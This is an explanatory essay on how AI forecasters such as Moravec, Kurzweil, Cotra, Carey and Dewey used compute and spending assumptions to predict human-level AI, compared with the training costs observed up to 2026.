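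The possibility that errors cancelled out matters most for Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. In 2026 this looks like a good guess. Astral Codex Ten describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and reports that John Crox, who reviewed one model of AI progress in 2025, got a date of 2030 from it after updating its growth rates. But Kurzweil also expected a $1,000 computer to have the power of a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ operations per second, by about 2029. In early 2025, $1,000 spent on a gaming card bought 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, about 20,000 times less. Even if that figure doubled every 1.7 years, it would still be about 3,000 times too low in 2030.

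If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will have come from enormous training runs on hardware that no household could afford. Kurzweil would deserve credit for the date, but an accurate date would not be evidence that $1,000 was the right budget. It is better to test the parts of his method separately. The price forecast failed, and the budget was far too small.

### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

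Yudkowsky's main objection is that no one can use a calculation based on the brain to predict when AI will arrive, whether it counts the compute needed to run the AI or to train it. He was mostly criticizing Cotra's 2020 forecast, but he considered Moravec's the same mistake.

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing they need given what they know. Anyone can plot the available computing on a graph, but nobody can plot what researchers know, and the computing they need keeps falling as they learn more. The brain shows only how much computing evolution needed with its very different methods. Yudkowsky compares this with energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains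 use energy so differently. He sees no reason to expect them to use computing more similarly.

Biology gives an extremely wide range for the computation required. At Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, one lifetime comes to 10²³ operations. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate of about 10⁴³ for all the brains in evolutionary history. The gap is 66 doublings, or more than 130 years if price-performance doubles every two years. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should think of the requirement as moving down through this range over time. In 1960, researchers with unlimited computing might have had to re-run evolution. By 2020 they needed far less, because they had gradient descent, which trains a neural network through repeated small corrections.

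He also doubted that methods improve at a steady percentage rate. If improvements only halved the computing needed for a task every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He found this absurd, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train a deep enough network.

Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI forecasting, replied in the comments that the computing used in AI had grown by many powers of ten over its history, while the human labor had grown by only a few. He therefore thought that computing explained more of the progress. He also thought Moravec's method was looking pretty good for such a difficult problem, even though AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts.

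Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a test that compared the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern program. Modern methods would have let somebody win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same computing by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more on this measure. But Christiano added that methods matter more if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, because the old methods hardly improve with more computing. Mark Xu, another commenter, reconciled the two results by suggesting that each method works well up to a certain amount of computing, and that researchers find a new one when hardware provides more than that. If they find it quickly enough, progress follows computing even though it could not have happened without the new methods.

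Part of the argument was about when Moravec had predicted AI would arrive, which depended on the budget assumed. In the dialogue, Moravec expects AI in about 2010, a prediction that had obviously failed by 2021. *Mind Children* gave two hardware dates, 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 computer, and Christiano read them as a broad range for AI itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the $1,000 computer was the relevant one, because research can only really start once computing is cheap, and then takes years to produce results.

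Researchers need to try many ideas, most of which fail, and they can't do that on a machine they have to share with a weapons laboratory. This is a better argument for a small budget than Moravec's comparison with the price of a worker. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, trained on two gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. However, the argument only helps predict when useful research can start. Once developers know what works, they can spend far more than $1,000.

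Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He objected that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build advanced AI.

The next five years mostly favored the people who tracked computing. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that AI had improved largely because developers built giant data centers, and that no change of method had made the old measurements useless. It counted only one break in the trends since Cotra's forecast, around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering. Yudkowsky had suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. By November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. These models also use training methods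 that GPT-3 did not, so they don't test his guess about scaling alone, but they were developed from the same approach.

Yudkowsky was still right to doubt comparisons with the brain. Training GPT-3 took as much computing as a human brain would use in 30 years by Moravec's estimate, and models of 2025 and 2026 took about a thousand times more, but neither number could be used to predict what those models would be able to do. Yudkowsky also expected AI well before Cotra's date of around 2050. That now looks correct, partly because better methods reduced the computing required faster than Cotra had assumed. The success of larger training runs is a good reason to forecast computing, but it doesn't show how much computing is enough for human-level AI.

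The growth in training compute doesn't support the fixed-budget forecasts, because most of it didn't come from falling prices. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 600-fold in the five years to 2025. If price-performance had grown throughout at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, it would have risen only sevenfold. A developer who kept to a constant budget and trained for the same number of months each time would therefore have had about one-eightieth of that compute by 2025.

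## How growing budgets entered the forecasts, 2018 to 2021

Forecasters started paying attention to growing budgets in May 2018, when OpenAI's *AI and compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The price of compute was falling much more slowly, so developers had to be spending more.

### OpenAI's trend

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 10²⁰ operations. Training AlexNet, at the start of the period, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Training AlphaGo Zero, at the end of the period in 2017, took about 1,860, more than 300,000 times as many. Doubling every two years, a common figure for chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

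Some of the growth came from chips designed for neural networks, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most projects trained on one to eight GPUs. By 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit. New methods, such as training on much larger batches of examples, then made even larger machines worth buying.

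AlexNet's two gaming cards cost about $1,000, the same budget Moravec assumed. OpenAI believed that by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost several million dollars. If that hardware cost $5 million, the budget had grown 5,000-fold, and better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 60. The larger budget therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in computing.

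OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012. Chips improved at roughly the same rate, so budgets can't have grown much over those decades. OpenAI thought unwillingness to pay for bigger experiments was probably part of the reason, and referred readers to Moravec's history of the field.

The two accounts don't quite agree. According to Moravec, the typical AI program stayed at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while OpenAI saw little effect of the years of low funding on training compute. However, OpenAI counted only systems that learned, included few from before 1990, and could estimate their compute only to within a factor of ten.

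### Carey's calculation

If spending was driving the growth in compute, that growth would end when developers ran out of money. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out when that would be. Carey used OpenAI's first published doubling time of 3.5 months, which means a tenfold increase about once a year. Computing prices were falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

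Carey used the cost of AlphaGo Zero as the starting point. DeepMind had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same chips from Google would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of its prices. That puts the final training run at about $3 million and the whole experiment at up to $10 million. Carey started from $10 million and asked how long the cost could keep growing.

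| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | Basis for the limit | Time until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | Yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of US output, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak | 5 to 6 years |

Carey made a small error in combining the two growth rates. The cost was actually rising tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, so the limits would be reached a few months earlier than Carey calculated.

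He also estimated that the trend could last three or four years longer if specialized hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper. He therefore concluded that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, ending between 2022 and 2028. *On AI and Compute*, a discussion from March 2019, started its count at AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and estimated that companies could sustain the trend only until late 2021. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic, telling a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

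Carey's figures show how much difference a growing budget can make to a hardware-based forecast. One of his possible requirements for human-level AI was enough computing to simulate a brain for 18 years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates that AI Impacts had collected, this comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero. On OpenAI's trend, an experiment would reach it in about three and a half years. With the budget frozen at $10 million, falling prices alone would have taken between 14 and 43 years. (AlphaGo Zero had already passed the same mark on Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain.)

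Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He reasoned that if recent progress in AI had required such an enormous increase in computing, each further increase would probably achieve less than people had assumed, and progress would slow once budgets stopped growing. In his view, anyone who had extrapolated from AI's achievements without knowing how much the computing cost should therefore move their forecast later.

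### The end of the trend

The trend was already ending when OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* later found that the computing used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's rate would have produced about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser (2022), in the Georgetown University report *AI and Compute*, similarly found that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, the 2012 network, which was only about twice AlphaGo Zero's multiple.

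Growth continued over a longer period, but more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates it at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling about every six months.

Carey was right that growth at OpenAI's rate would be brief, but it ended because developers didn't raise their budgets as fast as they could have, not because they had reached his limits. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, according to Rose Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which is less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a technology company could afford. Carey had allowed for slower growth in spending by calling his dates upper bounds. To forecast training compute, one has to estimate what developers will choose to pay as well as what they can afford.

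### Cotra's model

Cotra made that estimate part of her 2020 forecast. She asked in what year a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More exactly, it would make the economy double in two and a half years instead of 25. Her answer combines how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods reduce that amount, the price of computing, and how much developers will pay.

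For the training compute, she considered six comparisons with biology and gave each a probability. Epoch AI lists the results.

| Comparison | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
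| Genome | A network as fast as the brain has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Takes as much computing as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

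Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are too low. The whole distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

The horizon is how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every word, but a program learning a strategy game may have to play for ten minutes first. Bigger networks need more examples, and if each example takes longer, training takes more compute. Moving from one horizon to the next raises Cotra's median estimate of that compute about 300-fold.

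Cotra's beliefs about budgets influenced even these weights. Computing as much as a brain does in 30 years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would have cost only $10 million at her 2020 prices. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that if a transformative model cost a million dollars, somebody would very probably have trained one already. So she reduced the probability of low requirements, making smaller reductions as the cost rose towards $30 billion. People who expected AI within a few years thought she trusted markets too much.

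To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on an experiment by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that a 2019 network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute, which meant the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasons. Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a narrow test like AlexNet's, but nobody can measure the compute needed to train a transformative model before one exists. Such a model might also need separate improvements in vision, language and movement.

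Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, leveling off after roughly a millionfold improvement. She guessed this limit by supposing that the price of computing, which had fallen by 12 orders of magnitude in the previous 75 years, would fall by six in the next 80. She trusted her price forecast only until about 2040.

### Cotra's reasons for her spending figures

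Cotra called the budget "willingness to spend", the most any project would pay for the computation for one training run. She had in mind developers who believed they had a good chance of creating something extraordinary, even if they couldn't be sure it would be transformative.

Cotra put the budget for the largest training run in 2025 at $1 billion. The most expensive runs in 2020 cost a few million dollars, so the budget would have to double about every six months. She thought this was in line with recent growth and affordable for a company like Google. She also suspected that the largest runs were secret, and that somebody had probably already spent $2 million to $8 million training an unpublished model with two to eight times the computation of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. She thought companies were excited enough about neural networks to spend a few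 hundred million dollars on promising research before the models earned much.

For 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had over $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or another $100 billion to $500 billion. The companies would also grow if AI kept improving. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore seemed possible.

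Not all of that money would go into the final training run. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the cost of the whole project to between two and ten times the cost of the final run, so Cotra put the run itself at about $100 billion. To get from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, the budget has to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. (In the interview with Filan, she gave two and a half.)

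Cotra capped the long-run budget at 1% of the output of the world's largest national economy, which she expected to grow 3% a year. She based the cap on two American projects. The Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's output over five years, or about 0.3% a year. The Apollo program cost 3.6% over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year.

A transformative model would probably be worth more than either, so Cotra thought a country might spend 1% of its output each year for five years to build one. If the final training run takes a fifth of the money, it costs 1% of one year's output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts this at $233 billion for 2021 and uses that figure as the threshold for its projections. Carey had arrived at nearly the same limit, but for the whole experiment rather than the final training run alone.

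### What a frozen budget would have done

We can use Cotra's inputs to calculate how her forecast would have changed if she had kept the budget at $1 billion, as Moravec kept his at $1,000. This calculation, which is not Cotra's own, assumes that the budget keeps doubling every two years until 2040, whereas her curve slows as it approaches the cap.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Growing budget | FLOP with the growing budget | FLOP with $1 billion | Years until $1 billion buys as much as the growing budget |
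|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 12.5 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 19 |

By 2040 the growing budget has doubled seven and a half times, to about 180 times its original size. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so a developer with a fixed $1 billion has to wait 7.5 × 2.5 = 18.75 years, until almost 2059, to buy what the growing budget buys in 2040. If the growing budget is instead the $100 billion that Cotra expected in 2040, the wait is about 17 years. Both estimates are slightly too low because they ignore the slowdown she expected in price-performance.

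The effect on the date of transformative AI is smaller, because methods keep improving while the developer waits. Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the computing that $1 billion buys in 2025 falls short of it by a factor of 75 million, or 26 doublings. Cheaper computing closes 0.4 doublings of this gap each year. If better methods halve the requirement every three years from 2025, they close another 0.33 a year. A developer with a frozen budget would then close the gap in about 36 years, in 2061.

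Suppose instead that the budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US output, which would be about $500 billion by the late 2040s. The budget then doubles nine times, and the developer can afford the run in about 2048, about 12 years earlier than with a frozen budget. The 2048 date is close to Cotra's overall median of 2050.

Cotra tried some other spending assumptions while talking to Filan. Starting at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling the budget every year instead of every two and a half years raised the probability by 2036 from 20% to 25%. These changes are fairly small for such large increases in spending because her distribution spans 22 orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold increase in the budget covers only two of them.

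Other forecasters later predicted nearly frozen budgets. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how much the most expensive training run would cost. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, and their median forecast for 2050 implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow about 3.4-fold in 15 years. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters also expected prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but slower growth in spending was the largest cause of the delay.

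### Dewey's range of budgets

In mid-2021, Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, made a simpler estimate, giving a range of budgets instead of a growth rate. In *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, Dewey (2021) estimated that the largest training runs over the next 20 to 50 years might cost $1 billion to $100 billion.

The lower figure is based on spending in other sciences. Computer scientists had rarely needed expensive experiments, so a training run costing a few million dollars looked extravagant to them. But launching a satellite costs $10 million to $500 million, a Mars lander costs $1 billion to $3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, costs $1 billion a year to run. Dewey reasoned that if AI became a field with expensive experiments, its largest budgets could gradually rise to the same level.

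The upper figure assumes that countries compete over AI. Scaled to the US economy of 2020, the Manhattan Project would cost about $60 billion a year and Apollo about $140 billion. A project of that size could do a few training runs a year and spend $10 billion to $100 billion on each. Dewey thought companies might spend as much without government involvement, since Google alone already had about $180 billion in yearly revenue.

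He expected a dollar to buy between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ FLOP by then, up from 10¹⁷ in 2020. Multiplying by the budgets gives training runs of

$1 billion × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar = 10²⁸ FLOP

to

$100 billion × 10²³ FLOP per dollar = 10³⁴ FLOP.

At the lower end, the budget grows several hundredfold, from a few million dollars to $1 billion, while computing per dollar grows only 100-fold from its 2020 level. At the upper end, computing per dollar grows a millionfold and matters more than the budget. Dewey was also much less certain about prices than about budgets, with a 10,000-fold range for prices and a hundredfold range for budgets.

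Dewey concluded that there was a reasonable chance of training runs large enough to produce AI that matches people on all tasks except those hardest to train for. In Cotra's estimates, 10²⁸ FLOP is the lifetime median and 10³⁴ FLOP is just below the medium-horizon median. Dewey's estimate is cautious because he assumed no significant improvement in methods. He didn't say when budgets would reach each level, so the estimate gives no particular date. A year later he noted that it already felt out of date, mainly because researchers had learned to get better results by training on more data instead of enlarging the model.

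### The dispute over the cap

In the interview, Cotra described the plateau in spending as roughly a trillion dollars for one training run. Some critics thought this cap was absurdly high, while others thought it was much too low, pointing out that a machine able to speed up economic growth tenfold would be worth far more.

A reader of Cotra's draft questioned why the cap should depend on one country's economy. Large companies operate worldwide, so their spending might grow with the world economy. The reader thought this could double the cap two or three times, letting spending grow for another four to six years at Cotra's rate. Past government spending also may not be a good guide to what companies will spend. A company doesn't have to pay for welfare or an army, so it could put a larger share of its money into AI, but it has much less money than a country.

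Cotra replied that she had considered using world output. She would then have wanted a percentage lower than 1%, because it is harder to organize a project across the world than at the scale of a nation, and the lower percentage would have largely canceled the change. She also had more examples of national projects to compare with. She agreed that the cap was very uncertain. She thought it would be better to estimate how much profit a company could make from a transformative model and work out what it would be rational to pay.

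The reader doubted that the spending would be rational, since a company or its owner might pay for AI out of curiosity or generosity. Cotra agreed that this was possible but thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because they might be unable to raise enough money however profitable the model. She also told Filan that people avoid risk with such large sums, and that much of the benefit might go to society instead of the company that paid.

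Hadshar, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, regarded the Manhattan and Apollo comparisons as an upper bound, because governments might never start such a project and a company could spend 1% of a country's output only if wealth became very concentrated. The condition for companies looks easier to meet now. According to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the largest US technology companies were spending about $670 billion a year, or 2% of US output, on computing clusters in 2026. But this total covers several companies, which use the clusters for much more than one training run.

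Raising the cap can change the forecast only so much because, as Filan pointed out, spending can grow only a hundredfold from 1% of output before a project consumes the whole economy, and a hundredfold is small compared with the uncertainty about the computing required. A cap of 10% would have mattered mainly for the later dates in Cotra's forecast, because her budget didn't reach 1% until about 2050. If the budget doubled every year, it would reach 1% around 2035.

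A government could also spend up to the cap right away instead of waiting for companies to reach it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a US project with a similar share of national output could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. A developer with Cotra's 2020 prices and a budget that doubles every two years would not reach that amount until 2035.

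Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, argued in the comments on Hadshar's post that the spending inputs mattered much less than the training requirements. He replaced Cotra's distribution of training requirements with one he found more reasonable, kept her other inputs, and got a median date of about 2030. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters' nearly constant budgets would noticeably delay even that date. The commenter doubted, though, that anyone who accepted Kokotajlo's requirements would expect budgets to stay so low, since developers would have good reason to spend more if transformative AI were that cheap.

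## What developers spent, and how the spending forecasts fared

Cotra, Dewey and the superforecasters of 2022 had to guess how much developers would pay for a training run. By late 2026, researchers had estimated the cost of dozens of real runs. They base these estimates on the chips used, because developers seldom publish their costs.

### The cost of one training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated training costs for 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. Because a developer can reuse hardware after a run, they calculated an amortized cost, which includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, so new hardware loses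 about 8% of its value during a three-month run.

OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, had the highest amortized cost, at $40 million. Google's Gemini Ultra came next at $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times its amortized cost.

Amortized costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9. The team checked this by pricing each run at cloud rental prices for the chips. That made the runs about twice as expensive on average, but growth was almost the same, at 2.5-fold a year. When the team left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to guess, growth rose to about threefold. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, gave a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

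The forecasters defined their budgets differently, so their forecasts should be compared with different costs. Moravec and Kurzweil meant the price of buying a machine, so their $1,000 corresponds to the $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware. Cotra meant the cost of computation for one training run at rental prices, which was roughly $80 million for GPT-4.

None of these figures covers the whole project. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of staff, experiments and failed attempts. The total computing for each model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, and researchers' pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. These ranges imply that the whole project cost about 2 to 8 times as much as the final run, compared with the 2 to 10 times Cotra had assumed.

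### Why the cost of supercomputers grew more slowly

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured the purchase price of whole machines. It found that hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year across 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. The fastest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion.

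Part of the gap between 1.9 and 2.4 comes from longer training runs. If a developer trains for twice as long on the same machine, the amortized cost roughly doubles while the purchase price stays the same. Cottier and colleagues used an estimate that runs were getting 1.2 times as long each year. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 to remove this effect gives 2.0, close to the 1.9 for supercomputer costs.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the same team estimated purchase costs directly, they found growth of 2.5-fold a year. They attributed the mismatch to having data on different models for each calculation. The supercomputer study also started from a high base. Among its top ten machines in January 2019, the one with the most chips was Summit, a US government system with 27,648, and the largest machines of those years mostly did scientific research. AI companies started with smaller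 machines and caught up, so their budgets could grow faster than the cost of the world's leading system.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI measured how fast each grew for leading models from 2018 on.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
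|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | Two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | A third |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | Just over a quarter |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, while training compute measured directly grew 4.2-fold a year. The product is lower because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. Developers may also have used a larger share of their chips' capacity over time, but there is little data on this.

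We can estimate the growth in spending from the first two rows. Developers pay for chip-hours, so a run costs more if it uses more chips or lasts longer. Chip-hours grew 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6-fold a year. If the price of a chip-hour stayed about the same, the budget for one run also grew 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold growth in amortized cost. The remaining 1.41-fold growth, from faster chips, is then the improvement in price-performance.

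More recent figures give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. By either calculation, larger budgets account for about three-quarters of the doublings in training compute and cheaper computing for about a quarter. OpenAI's figures for 2012 to 2018 had implied about two-thirds for budgets.

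Lengthening training runs can't add to the growth in training compute for much longer, because a run of more than about nine months is a poor investment and Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Developers could keep training compute growing at the same rate by adding chips faster, but their hardware costs would then grow faster too.

### One run, one company and the whole industry

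By 2026 a training run accounted for a small part of what AI companies spent on computing, so a company's total overstates the budget for one run.

| What the money buys | Amount | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The costliest known training run, amortized | About $400 million by July 2026 | Twofold since GPT-4 |
| Computing for OpenAI for a year | $50 billion planned for 2026 | Threefold |
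| Computing for Anthropic for a year | Close to $40 billion, at the rate of mid-2026 | Fourfold |
| AI chips and data centers worldwide | Approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 | 1.7-fold for the largest cloud companies |

The first row comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026, the record had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That rise took a little over three years, so the record about doubled each year on average.

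That is much slower than the 3.5-fold growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. A record depends on a single model, and GPT-4 may have been unusually expensive for its time. Companies have also become more secretive. Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, so its database could be missing a costlier run.

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive announced model would cost $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024. No known training run had cost that much by July 2026.

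OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the testimony and compares it with the company's electricity use. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also became more efficient, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

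OpenAI uses its computing for training, research and answering users' questions. A $400 million training run would take less than 1% of its 2026 budget. Carey had expected spending on a single experiment to rise until a company could afford no more, but by 2026 OpenAI could afford a run many times larger than any known one.

Anthropic's spending started lower and grew faster. It rose from $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of this money goes to xAI, a competitor, under an agreement to rent all of its first Colossus data center and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year.

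Investment in data centers is even larger, because most AI computing isn't used by the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models or did other work, such as choosing what people see on social media. In 2026, the industry's investment was approaching a trillion dollars a year, an amount equal to almost 1% of world output.

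A data center that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build. The largest known data center in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had as much computing power as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A purchase on this scale is a budget for computing in general, because the owner can divide the machine among many training runs, experiments and customers, as Anthropic's rental shows.

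### How the forecasts compare

Cotra in 2020 and the superforecasters in 2022 both predicted the cost of the largest training run. The superforecasters' forecast was much less accurate, even though they had two more years of data and were predicting a nearer date.

| | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra, 2020 | Estimates of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $40 million in 2023, about $400 million by July 2026 |
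| Doubling time of spending after that | 8.4 years | 2 to 2.5 years | About 1 year between 2023 and 2026 |
| Chance that enough compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050 | 20% | 46% | |
| Median date of transformative AI | About 2090 | About 2050 | |

The tournament closed at the end of October 2022. GPT-4 came out less than five months later, and its training had already cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. The slow doubling time they predicted implies that the most expensive training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, but developers spent more than that on a single run before the middle of 2026.

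Hadshar collected the forecasters' reasons. Many multiplied the current cost by a modest amount. They argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of training text would favor smaller models. Some thought companies had trained large models partly for status. Those who gave higher forecasts looked at company budgets and past megaprojects, as Cotra had, and assumed spending would climb quickly towards those levels.

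The arguments for low spending had some basis in 2022. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and newer data showed training compute doubling about every six months, more slowly than in OpenAI's trend. But that was still rapid growth, and the superforecasters, with a doubling time of 8.4 years, assumed that spending would almost stop growing after 2024. ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament closed, and investment surged. A forecaster who multiplies current spending by a modest factor will miss a change like this, because companies can raise their budgets as soon as they see a reason to.

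The 40-year gap between the two median dates isn't all due to spending. The superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5. But they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, though their forecast covered only image recognition. Their most optimistic inputs gave a median of about 2065. They also didn't accept Cotra's model. When asked directly, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at under 4%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

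In 2022, Cotra wrote that the market downturn made her forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely. In the same update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, so her other changes far outweighed her doubts about spending. For example, she now expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, nearly ten times her earlier figure, because chips had improved, large companies got discounts, and developers were keeping their chips busier.

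Her original forecast of training compute was close. Her inputs implied a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists was for Grok 4, which xAI released that year, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra's forecast of training compute may have been right partly because two errors canceled. If Grok 4, the record training run, cost about $400 million on an amortized basis, her budget was two and a half times too high and her price-performance estimate was three times too low. At rental prices, the same run would have cost perhaps $800 million, and both estimates would have been nearly right.

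### Alexander's assessment and a reply

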